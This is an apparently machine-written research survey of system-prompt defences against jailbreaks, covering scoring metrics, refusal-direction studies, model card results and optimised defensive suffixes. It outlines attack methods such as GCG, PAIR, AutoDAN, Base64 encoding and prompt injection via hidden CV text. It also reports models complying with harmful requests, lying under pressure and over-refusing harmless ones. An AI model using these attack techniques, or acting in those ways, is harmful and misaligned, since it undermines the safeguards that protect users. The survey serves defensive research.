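# System-prompt defences against jailbreaks: transfer to new harmful queries and resistance to adaptive attacks

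## Jailbreaks, system prompts and how success is scored

A safety prompt is text that a developer adds to a language model's input so that the model refuses harmful requests. Most safety prompts sit in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user normally cannot edit. Some are placed around the user's message instead. Safety prompts are easy to add because the developer only writes a few sentences of ordinary English and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They are meant to defend against jailbreaks, which are user inputs designed to make the model give harmful help that it would normally refuse.

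Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested eight small chat models on a hundred harmful questions, roughly like a request for advice on holding someone captive. Version 0.2 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model complied with 27% of the questions when they came alone, and with 3% when a short safety prompt came first.

The 3% rate does not apply to a user who wraps the request in a story or role-play and rewords it when the model refuses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 300 harmful tasks. With a plain system prompt and a fixed set of requests, the model gave harmful answers on 34.0% of tasks. Adding a "self-reminder", a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests, reduced this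 to 23.3%. When a second language model played the attacker, with up to ten attempts at each task, the rate with the reminder rose to 60.3%, which is higher than the rate for fixed requests without it. The reminder still helped, since the same attacker succeeded on 74.3% of tasks when it was removed.

### One sequence of tokens

A chat model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any earlier replies as a single sequence of tokens, each a word or part of one, even though the chat window keeps them apart. OpenAI (2025) describes the layout in its guide to the "harmony" format, which its open-weight gpt-oss models use. Each message begins with a special token, followed by the name of a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), another special token, the text and a closing token. The software joins the messages and stops just after the marker that opens the assistant's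 turn. The model then produces its reply by predicting what comes next, one token at a time. In this format the "developer" message holds what most people call the system prompt, while the "system" message holds basic information such as the date. Other model families mark the same roles with different tokens, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents.

OpenAI's guide also gives an order of priority for conflicting instructions, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. Nothing in the format enforces that order. The role markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and every token passes through the same embedding, which turns it into a list of numbers. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that the embedding doesn't encode who wrote a token, so the word "you" gets the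 same numbers in the system prompt as in the user's message. They also argue that no defence working purely inside such a model can be perfect. Their argument assumes that trusted and untrusted text still overlap in the model's deeper layers, which a sceptic might dispute, and their conclusion allows any failure rate above zero, whether one in two or one in a billion.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a programmer can pass commands and data to a database so that the engine can never read the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent barrier; they only predict the next token.

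Models favour the developer's text because they are trained to. Companies typically teach the order of priority through dedicated alignment training, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), but a model can still give the user's request too much weight. The effect of training varies between models. On the safety tasks in *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models respect the order, GPT-4o scored about 94 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-70B scored in the twenties. Adding a paragraph that explicitly stated the order made no noticeable difference to either model's score. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports a similar result for conflicting instructions in general. Even with the priority spelled out, the best model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction only 63.8% of the time when the instructions were simple, and the best result on longer, richer instructions was 47.5%.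 These models are old now, so the numbers are better evidence about the mechanism than about current products.

A safety prompt is a written warning that relies on this habit. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

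A jailbreak is an attack by the user, whereas a prompt injection arrives in something the model reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the user may be innocent. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction. It describes a jailbreak as the main user's attempt to get around restrictions on the model's output, and an "indirect prompt injection" as an attack by a third party that often harms the user.

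Writers use these terms inconsistently. NIST also classifies certain attacks by the user as "direct prompt injection", and Bayoumi and colleagues use that phrase for jailbreaks. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about these systems, complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Using "prompt injection" only for attacks in third-party text avoids the confusion.

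A developer can mark off a CV as a separate block of text and tell the model to treat it purely as data, but a jailbreak has no such block because the attack is the entire user message, which the model is meant to act on. Bayoumi and colleagues took three prompt-injection defences that rely on a separate block of data and tested them on jailbreaks. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of them reduced the rate of harmful answers, which was 34.0%, 36.7% and 38.0% with the defences and 34.0% without. They conclude that these methods give no protection against jailbreaks, but in their own tests on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 21.7% to between 12.3% and 16.3%.

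### Two rates, and why neither is enough

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where *y* is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, the *x*ᵢ are the *N* prompts that try to elicit it, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and every kind of judge makes mistakes. Under HarmBench's criteria a reply counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it did it badly. Broken malicious code still counts. The rate therefore measures willingness more than danger.

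The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. Mazeika and colleagues use the number of prompts, while Bayoumi and colleagues use the number of tasks and score a task as lost if any of the attacker's attempts succeeds. The per-task rate therefore rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on about 65% of tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the same model could be reported with a rate of 10% or 65%.

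The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A few invented models show why the two rates need each other:

| Invented model | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Model A | 10% | 5% |
| Model A with a stern safety prompt | 3% | 15% |

The model in the first row scores best on attack success alone, but it is useless. The last two rows are closer to the choice a developer faces. The stern prompt cuts attack success from 10% to 3%, but it may do this by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

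Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate the two possibilities. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and *FA* the share of harmless ones it refuses, and let *z* be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

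$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

Here *d′* measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and it is zero for the coin-flipper. The criterion *c* (a different quantity from the judge *c* above) measures reluctance to refuse, so a model with a lower value refuses more readily. If every harmful request that fails ends in a refusal, Model A's *d′* is about 2.9 with or without the stern prompt, but the prompt lowers its criterion from 0.18 to −0.42.

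Real system prompts seem to behave much like the invented one. Gupta and Tanwisuth tried eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. In all 13, prompts that stressed refusing made the model readier to refuse than prompts that stressed answering, while *d′* changed less, and in different directions for different models. Three of the 13 were leading commercial models tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mostly from the ten open-weight models. Older data from Zheng and colleagues show a starker case. Llama-2-chat complied with none of their harmful questions, with or without a safety prompt, so its attack success rate stayed at zero, but adding Meta's standard safety prompt raised its false refusals from 4% to 21%.

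### The test sets and the attacks

Six collections of requests supply most of the numbers in this field.

- AdvBench is a 2023 set of harmful requests, released with the GCG attack described below.
- MaliciousInstruct is another 2023 set of harmful requests.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each with a harmless twin on the same topic.
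- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, along with a purpose-trained model as judge.
- XSTest has 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones, and 200 unsafe requests in closely matching words.
- OR-Bench, like the safe half of XSTest, tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

The older sets of harmful requests have several problems. Chao and colleagues criticise them for containing duplicates and tasks that no model could carry out. One of HarmBench's creators spent ten minutes with Google on 20 requests from each of the two 2023 sets and found answers to about half. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped AdvBench and JailbreakBench from their experiments because their two models, with no defence, gave harmful answers to only 0.7% and 2.2% of the requests, which left little room for a safety prompt to show improvement. In addition, 18% of the harmful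 requests in JailbreakBench come from AdvBench, so a developer who tunes a prompt on one set and tests it on the other is partly testing on requests already used for tuning.

The attacks fall into families too. The oldest are framings that people write by hand, such as a role-play or a persona. In a second family, an algorithm searches for strings of tokens that make a refusal unlikely. The best known of these attacks is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which needs access to the model's internals and produces text that looks like gibberish. A third family uses another language model to write the attack, read the reply and revise it. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) works this way. It needs only the access an ordinary user has, and its prompts read like normal conversation. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Peng, Chen and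 colleagues since updated to cover work through 2026, now counts six families.

A defence's success against one family of attacks is weak evidence that it will work against another. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse prompts that GCG had produced, and GCG then succeeded against it only 5.9% of the time, the lowest rate of any model they tested. The training helped much less against PAIR. Unlike this training, a safety prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the same concern applies to it.

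Most published results for safety prompts come from static evaluations, in which researchers run a fixed set of attack prompts with and without the defence. These evaluations do not measure whether the protection transfers to out-of-domain harmful requests, meaning ones unlike those the developer used to write or optimise the prompt. They also do not measure whether it survives an adaptive attack, in which the attacker changes their approach in response to the specific defence.

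## Written safety prompts and how they change a model's answers

Meta and Mistral each published a default safety prompt for their early open-weight models, to be placed in the system prompt. Zheng and colleagues based their experiments on these two texts. Meta's prompt for Llama 2 describes the model as "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and tells it to answer "as helpfully as possible, while being safe". It also prohibits "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content" and ends by asking the model not to share false information. Mistral's shorter prompt tells the model to assist "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content.

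Both texts are very general. They don't mention jailbreaks, describe what a harmful request looks like, or give a rule for cases where helpfulness and safety conflict.

### Reminders, priorities, examples and delimiters

Bayoumi and colleagues tested the self-reminder, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023. Their version is a note placed after the user's message, so the model reads it last before replying. It tells the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions embedded in the message. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder cut the rate of harmful answers to a fixed set of requests from 21.7% to 8.0%, a larger relative drop than on Qwen2.5-7B.

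Goal prioritisation adds the missing rule for conflicts: safety comes before helpfulness. Developers can attach it before or after the user's message.

A developer can also put examples before the user's message instead of instructions. Each example is a harmful request followed by a refusal. A language model continues the text it is given, so earlier refusals make another refusal more likely. Attackers exploit the same tendency by filling the input with examples of compliance.

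*Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the self-reminder with goal prioritisation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using six kinds of attack built on AdvBench requests. On average, the attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time with no defence, 10.0% with goal prioritisation and 6.3% with the self-reminder. But two prompts with much the same message can be weak against different attacks. Against the attack that uses examples of compliance, goal prioritisation cut the success rate from 69% to 2%, while the self-reminder only cut it to 29%. Against AutoDAN, which evolves readable attack prompts with a genetic algorithm, the self-reminder cut the rate from 64% to zero, while goal prioritisation only cut it to 52%. Goal prioritisation also made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

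With spotlighting, the developer puts delimiters around text and adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to treat everything inside them as data, not instructions. The method comes from work on prompt injection, but Bayoumi and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks by putting the delimiters around the user's whole message. It worked better than any other single prompt they tried, reducing harmful answers from 34.0% to 20.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.7% to 7.0% on Llama-3.1-8B.

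The reason is unclear. Both models still answered most harmless questions, which they could not have done if they had treated the whole message as data, since there would have been no request to answer. The line in the system prompt may simply act as another warning. A simpler version, an instruction before the message to disregard any directives inside it, reduced the rates to 24.0% and 14.3%.

Wording varies considerably within each of these kinds, so a result for one wording may not hold for another. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, wrote three different safety instructions to append to the user's input, as a baseline for a training-based defence. One laid out explicit steps, one prescribed an output format, and one gave conversational guidance.

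### Safety prompts in deployed products

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has described its use of safety prompts in a series of model cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing and safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a "basic refusal policy" that the company puts in the system prompt. The policy tells the model to decline queries that show clear intent to do something that threatens severe, imminent harm to others, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud or hacking. It puts extra emphasis on cyber weapons and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. xAI also warns the model about jailbreaks, and it runs separate filters on users' inputs.

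The coding model had a similar arrangement, which xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) calls a "fixed system prompt prefix". According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI inserts its safety prompt before every conversation and appends the customer's system message to it. The customer therefore controls only the later part of the system prompt. xAI trained the model to obey further instructions as long as they don't violate the policy.

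xAI measured refusals on thousands of queries with clear criminal intent, using another model to grade the answers. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks added to the user or system message. Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast answered between 0% and 1% of the queries in every version. xAI writes that including the policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces response rate on harmful queries", and that the warning about jailbreaks greatly reduces attack success.

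Those claims may well be true, but the cards give rates only with the prompt in place, so a reader can't tell how much of the near-zero rate comes from the prompt and how much from training. xAI also writes that the policy makes refusals "more precise", because the model reasons about it and declines only requests with clear harmful intent. The cards give no false refusal rate to support this. And Grok 4 Fast scored almost the same with its reasoning switched off, although a difference would be hard to detect with rates this close to zero.

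The near-zero rates also cover only English queries. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company mistakenly left out the query set's other five languages when it tested earlier models. With all six languages included and the production system prompt in place, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful queries in its reasoning mode and 5% without reasoning. xAI warns against comparing these figures directly with the older ones.

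A test reported by CyberScoop provides some outside evidence on the missing comparison. SplxAI, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4. The company found the model "really easy to jailbreak" without a system prompt, and concluded that good system prompts made a real difference.

The only proper comparison with and without a written instruction in the Grok 4 Fast card concerns honesty. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47% of the time with reasoning and 63% without. When xAI added a few sentences telling the model to answer truthfully, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. The much larger drop with reasoning somewhat supports xAI's view that a model makes better use of a written policy when it can reason about it, though lying and harmful compliance are different behaviours.

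In 2026 xAI relied more on training. According to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company fine-tuned the model on examples in which it reasons about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful queries to help it distinguish between them. The card also reports a side effect of making models follow system prompts more closely. In automated audits where the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4 cooperated 16% of the time, Grok 4.1 20% and Grok 4.20 32%. A safety prompt depends on the model obeying the system prompt, but that obedience also makes harmful system prompts more effective. This is a real drawback for a company that lets customers write part of the system prompt.

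These products still use safety prompts. Microsoft's catalogue page for one Grok model, *Grok-4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*, requires customers to use system safety messages together with Microsoft's content filter, after the company's own evaluation found the model less safe than others it offers in the same way. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) describes system prompts as one layer of protection alongside safety training and filters. The prompts give special attention to weapons of mass destruction, but they also discourage the model from refusing harmless or hypothetical discussions. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of requests in xAI's standard set of jailbreaks and 3.9% of those in StrongREJECT, a public test. These rates measure all the production safeguards together, so they can't show how much the prompt contributes.

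### Recognition or readiness

Zheng and colleagues proposed two hypotheses for how a safety prompt might stop a model from answering harmful questions. The recognition hypothesis is that the model fails to recognise the harm without the prompt, which helps it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The readiness hypothesis is that the model can already tell them apart but answers anyway, and the prompt makes it more likely to refuse.

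If safety prompts improve a model's ability to recognise harm, a well-written one might catch harmful requests that nobody anticipated when writing it and that the model would otherwise miss. If they only make the model readier to refuse, it will still miss requests that it doesn't already recognise as harmful.

To separate them, Zheng and colleagues needed harmful and harmless questions that were otherwise as similar as possible. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that used the same verb. In one pair, the harmful question is how to construct a false narrative to deceive others, and the harmless one is how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. They dropped any pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused to answer, checked the rest by hand, and chose pairs of similar length. That left 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8.

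They put the questions to eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, with no safety prompt and with each of three: Meta's default, Mistral's, and a short version consisting of the first two sentences of Meta's. They drew 20 answers to each question. A safety classifier called LlamaGuard judged the answers to harmful questions, and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" picked out refusals of harmless ones. The share of harmful questions with which each model complied varied widely:

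| Model | No prompt | Meta default | Mistral | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CodeLlama-instruct | 4% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Orca 2 | 54% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral-instruct 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 31% | 55% |
| Mistral-instruct 0.2 | 27% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 21% | 29% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58% | 3% | 5% | 6% |

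The choice of prompt hardly mattered for Orca 2, but for version 0.1 of Mistral's model, compliance was 20% under Meta's full prompt and 55% under the short one. Mistral's own prompt also did worse than Meta's on that model.

The percentages in the table overstate how often a user who asks once would get a harmful answer. They better describe a user who can keep regenerating the answer. The counts in the paper's appendix imply that a model was scored as complying with a question if any of its 20 answers was harmful. Under Meta's prompt, Mistral 0.1 complied with 20 of the 100 questions, but only 47 of its 2,000 answers, or about 2%, were harmful. Even the short prompt more than halved the share of harmful answers, from 52% without a prompt to 23%.

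### Inside the model

The models' behaviour alone doesn't show which hypothesis is right, so Zheng and colleagues looked at the models' internal representations. A model computes a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers, for each input token. The researchers took the last input token's hidden state from the top layer. The model uses this state to predict the first word of its reply, so the state should reflect both how the model has interpreted the question and how it is about to respond.

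The researchers ran every question through each model four times, once with no safety prompt and once with each of the three, which gave 800 such states per model. They reduced these states to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They could then plot every question as a point and see how the safety prompts moved it.

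Without a safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups that a straight line could divide. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups but did not noticeably widen the separation between them. The direction of movement was similar for all three prompts.

To find out what the movement meant, the researchers coloured each point by how often the model had refused that question in its 20 answers. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum, to these refusal rates. In symbols, with *x* as the hidden state,

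$$g(x) = V^\top (x - a), \qquad f_r(x) = w_r^\top g(x) + b_r$$

Here *a* centres the data, the columns of *V* are the principal components, and *g*(*x*) is the point's position on the reduced map. The number *f*ᵣ(*x*) is the log-odds of refusal, meaning the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing. The vector *w*ᵣ points the way in which refusal becomes more likely, and this is the refusal direction. If *x*₀ is a question's hidden state without a safety prompt and *x*ₛ its state with one, the predicted effect of the prompt is

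$$f_r(x_s) - f_r(x_0) = w_r^\top \big( g(x_s) - g(x_0) \big)$$

which is the part of the movement that lies along the refusal direction. Zheng and colleagues found that the movements usually had such a part, most clearly for harmful questions. They concluded that the recognition hypothesis fails and the readiness hypothesis holds.

The evidence that safety prompts make models readier to refuse is stronger than the evidence that they don't improve recognition of harm. The researchers judged from two-dimensional plots how well harmful and harmless questions separated, and those two dimensions captured only 23% to 55% of the variation in the hidden states, depending on the model. They found no clear separation in the next four components, with or without safety prompts, but the remaining components could still hold finer distinctions about harm. They also discarded some question pairs, including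 ones whose harmless question sounded suspicious, such as how to smuggle important documents past a security checkpoint. The questions they kept were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, which left little room for safety prompts to improve recognition.

A later experiment in the same paper went beyond observation by using an algorithm to tune Meta's prompt, then measuring compliance on a different set of harmful questions. Tuning the prompt only to separate harmful from harmless questions lowered average compliance from 9.8% to 7.8%. Tuning it to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones against it lowered compliance to 1.8%. If poor recognition had been the main problem, tuning for separation should have helped more.

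### Evidence from newer models

Zheng and colleagues' refusal direction started as a correlation, but other researchers have since shown that directions of this kind affect a model's behaviour. They usually find the direction by comparing, at each layer, the hidden states for requests the model refuses with those for requests it accepts. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes this procedure and cites earlier work in which suppressing the direction removed the model's refusals.

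The paper also proposes a method that strengthens refusal when the model's hidden state already points towards refusal, and strengthens acceptance otherwise. This moves the two kinds of request further apart, whereas the written safety prompts in Zheng and colleagues' study moved both kinds in the same direction.

Gupta and Tanwisuth come closest to a modern test of the two hypotheses, though they measured only behaviour, not the models' internals. They asked whether a more carefully written prompt helps a model separate harmful from harmless requests. Each prompt had a vague version, an explicit version with concrete conditions, and a version that added a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure. Making the prompts more specific lowered the average criterion *c* from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36, which means the models refused more readily. The separation *d′* stayed almost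 flat, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. A developer who spells out exactly what to refuse will therefore probably get more refusals without making the model noticeably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The average criterion was 0.30 for prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering. At those averages, a model with a *d′* of 2.4 would refuse about 82% of harmful requests and about 7% of harmless ones when the prompt stressed refusing, compared with about 74% and 4% when it stressed answering. The choice of model affected *d′* far more than the choice of prompt did.

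The kind of prompt did have a small effect on *d′*, so the recognition hypothesis cannot be ruled out entirely. Oddly, *d′* was highest for prompts that stressed answering (2.46), ahead of prompts that told the model to ask for clarification (2.28) or rely on evidence (2.25). All these figures also depend on noisy labels. A language model sorted the answers into six categories, and a person who checked 105 answers from the three commercial models agreed with its labels on 69% of them.

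These results are some evidence against xAI's claim that a written policy makes refusals more precise. They don't refute it, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested short single-purpose prompts rather than xAI's policy, but xAI's cards don't include this measurement at all.

A model can become more ready to refuse without any safety instruction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a test on Olmo-3-7B, a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as a chat assistant. When the researchers started its reply with an apology, the model refused both unsafe and safe requests, including a question about how to stop a Python process. The cue was in the reply rather than in a system prompt, but the effect resembles the one in Zheng and colleagues' plots.

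*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that safety training also teaches models to refuse cues that merely appeared alongside harm in the training examples, such as descriptions of harmless events and ordinary ways of asking for help. This may qualify the idea that models already recognise harm. Models refused these phrases less often when the researchers reworded them to look less like the original training queries. They were also more likely to refuse harmless questions whose hidden states were close to those of the cues.

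So the apparent recognition in a plot may partly be resemblance to past training examples. Zheng and colleagues matched the verbs in their harmful and harmless questions, which doesn't rule this out because the other words differ. The harmful questions contain words such as "deceive" and "crime", while the harmless ones mention bridges and family trips.

### What a general push towards refusal predicts

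Suppose that a safety prompt adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusal for every request. Real prompts are less uniform than this, as the larger movement of harmful questions shows, but the simple case makes the predictions clear. With an invented increase of 3, the chances of refusal would change as follows:

| Invented request | Without prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the model is undecided | 50% | 95% |
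| Harmless, but resembles a harmful request | 10% | 69% |
| Plainly harmless | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harmful, but the model takes it for harmless | 0.1% | 2% |

A push of this kind should transfer to new topics because it acts on the model's overall tendency to refuse. It should help with any harmful request that the model already partly recognises, even if the prompt's writer didn't think of the topic. Listing more topics in the prompt should therefore matter less than it seems to, which fits the flat *d′* that Gupta and Tanwisuth found for more explicit prompts.

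A safety prompt will probably also make a model refuse more harmless requests, mostly those that look suspicious. The model is so unlikely to refuse plainly harmless requests that even a strong safety prompt has little effect on them. In Zheng and colleagues' data, Meta's prompt cut OpenChat 3.5's harmful answers from 959 to 15 out of 2,000, while its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0 to 2. A developer who tests a prompt only on plainly harmless questions could therefore miss an increase in refusals of suspicious-looking ones.

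The readiness hypothesis implies that a safety prompt should fail when the model doesn't recognise the harm. It should therefore help with only one of the two weaknesses that Yang and colleagues say jailbreaks exploit. Some attacks set up a competing goal, such as staying in character in a role-play, so that the model answers despite the harm. A safety prompt could counter these by adding pressure to refuse. Other attacks change the form of a request, for example with slang or a rare language, until it no longer resembles what safety training covered. Such requests belong in the last row of the table. Zheng and colleagues note that all their own questions were unambiguous, whereas an attacker can paraphrase a harmful request so that it looks harmless. They add that safety prompts alone are "far from sufficient" without extensive safety training.

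One result from Xiong and colleagues doesn't fit this prediction neatly. They tested requests written in Base64, which encodes ordinary text as strings of letters and digits. With no defence, the attack succeeded against Llama 2 on 99% of requests, which suggests that the encoding hid the harm. But the self-reminder cut the rate to 3%, and goal prioritisation cut it to zero. The model may have been able to read more of the encoded text than its answers without a defence suggested. Or the prompts may have made it refuse anything that looked odd, in which case it would presumably also refuse harmless messages in Base64.

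## Safety prompts found by optimisation

A developer can improve a safety prompt by rewriting it by hand and testing each version, but this is slow, and small changes in wording can have large effects that are hard to predict. A program can try tens of thousands of versions in a few hours. Researchers have built several such programs since 2024 but disagree about what makes a prompt good and which requests to test it on.

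Searching for a safety prompt requires a set of candidate prompts, some example requests, a score, and a rule for improving the current candidate. The candidates can be ordinary text or vectors, the lists of numbers that a model normally looks up for each token. A developer who controls the model can feed it vectors that correspond to no token, which gives the search far more freedom but produces a prompt that can't be typed as text.

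The attack success rate is a poor guide for a search because measuring it means generating and judging full answers, and most small changes to a prompt leave it unchanged. Most of these programs instead score a prompt by the probability that the model gives to one particular reply, such as a sentence of apology. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the program can calculate the probability of a whole refusal without generating anything. The search tries to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss. A refusal with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6.

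A low loss doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Zheng and colleagues found that models sometimes open with a refusal and then comply anyway.

The update rule depends on whether the candidates are vectors or text. With vectors, the program computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust every number to reduce the loss, and takes a small step in that direction. Text can't be adjusted in small steps because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Two of the designs below use the method from the GCG attack instead. They use the gradient to estimate which token swaps would help most, measure the true loss for a random sample of those swaps, and keep the best. The defences reverse GCG's goal by making a refusal likely rather than unlikely, but the text they produce looks like gibberish, as GCG's does.

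### Searching against an attacker

A prompt that produces refusals of plain harmful requests may fail once someone adds a jailbreak. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, put the attacker inside the search. Their method, RPO, looks for a suffix, a string of tokens that the developer adds after the user's message. With the suffix *p* written in explicitly, the objective is

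$$\min_{p}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}^{*}, p) \quad \text{where} \quad \tilde{x}^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(\tilde{x}, p)$$

Here *x̂* is a plain harmful request and 𝒜(*x̂*) is the set of jailbroken versions of it. The adversarial loss is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer, and the safe loss is low when it is likely to refuse. The attacker picks the version that works best against the current suffix, and the defender then improves the suffix against that version. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, after games in which one player minimises what the other maximises. As written, each side minimises its own loss, but lowering one loss tends to raise the other.

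The program starts with an arbitrary suffix and attaches it to every training request. At regular intervals, it applies each available jailbreak to each request and keeps the jailbreak with the lowest adversarial loss. Between these rounds, it swaps tokens in the suffix to make refusals more likely. It sums the safe loss over all the requests so that a single suffix has to work for all of them.

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B with a 20-token suffix and 25 randomly chosen AdvBench instructions. They used three types of attack: GCG, PAIR and a fixed collection of hand-written jailbreaks. At each of the 500 steps, the search considered the 256 most promising replacements for a token and measured 64 of them exactly. Generating new GCG and PAIR prompts against the current suffix takes a lot of computation, so the search reselected the attacks only every 50 steps, or about ten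 times in the whole run.

Those attacks may also have been rather weak. On JailbreakBench, the hand-written jailbreaks never worked against Llama-2-7B, even without a defence, while GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and PAIR on 4%. HarmBench's version of GCG succeeded 31.9% of the time against the same model, so the search probably included some strong attacks. But withstanding the worst attack in the set is easier for a model that already refuses nearly everything. Zhou and colleagues report that optimising a defensive suffix took about an eighth as much computation as optimising a GCG attack suffix, which they attribute to the model's existing tendency to refuse.

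RPO's objective has no term for harmless requests, so a suffix that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues report that this didn't happen. They suggest that the suffix only strengthens a refusal mechanism the model already has, which is similar to the readiness hypothesis.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, added the missing term. Their method, PAT, looks for a prefix *d* that goes before the user's message. It trains the prefix against an attack string *a*, which goes after a harmful request *x*. If ⊕ means joining pieces of text, and ℒ(input, reply) is the loss on a given reply, the two updates are

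$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathcal{L}(d \oplus x \oplus a,\ y_{\text{comply}})$$

$$d^{*} = \arg\min_{d}\ \big[\, \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(d \oplus x',\ y_{\text{help}}) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}(d \oplus x \oplus a,\ y_{\text{refuse}}) \,\big]$$

In the first line, the program changes the attack string so that the model is more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. In the second, it changes the prefix so that the model refuses the attacked request but still answers a harmless question *x′* normally. The weight *α* sets the balance between these two goals. Mo and colleagues found that a smaller *α* gave better protection and worse ordinary performance, as expected from the formula.

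The program alternates between the two updates, so the attack string changes every round rather than every fiftieth step. Mo and colleagues used a 15-token prefix, a 20-token attack string and 100 rounds. They took 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search queries. As target refusals, they used the model's own replies to the plain harmful requests.

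PAT's attacker adapts more often than RPO's, but its only technique is to adjust a single string shared by all the harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues, working at about the same time, suggested that training on GCG alone might limit how well PAT's protection transfers. RPO covers a wider range of attacks, including readable ones. The two papers don't establish whether frequent updates or a wider range of attacks matters more, because the methods also differ in where they place the text and how they treat harmless requests.

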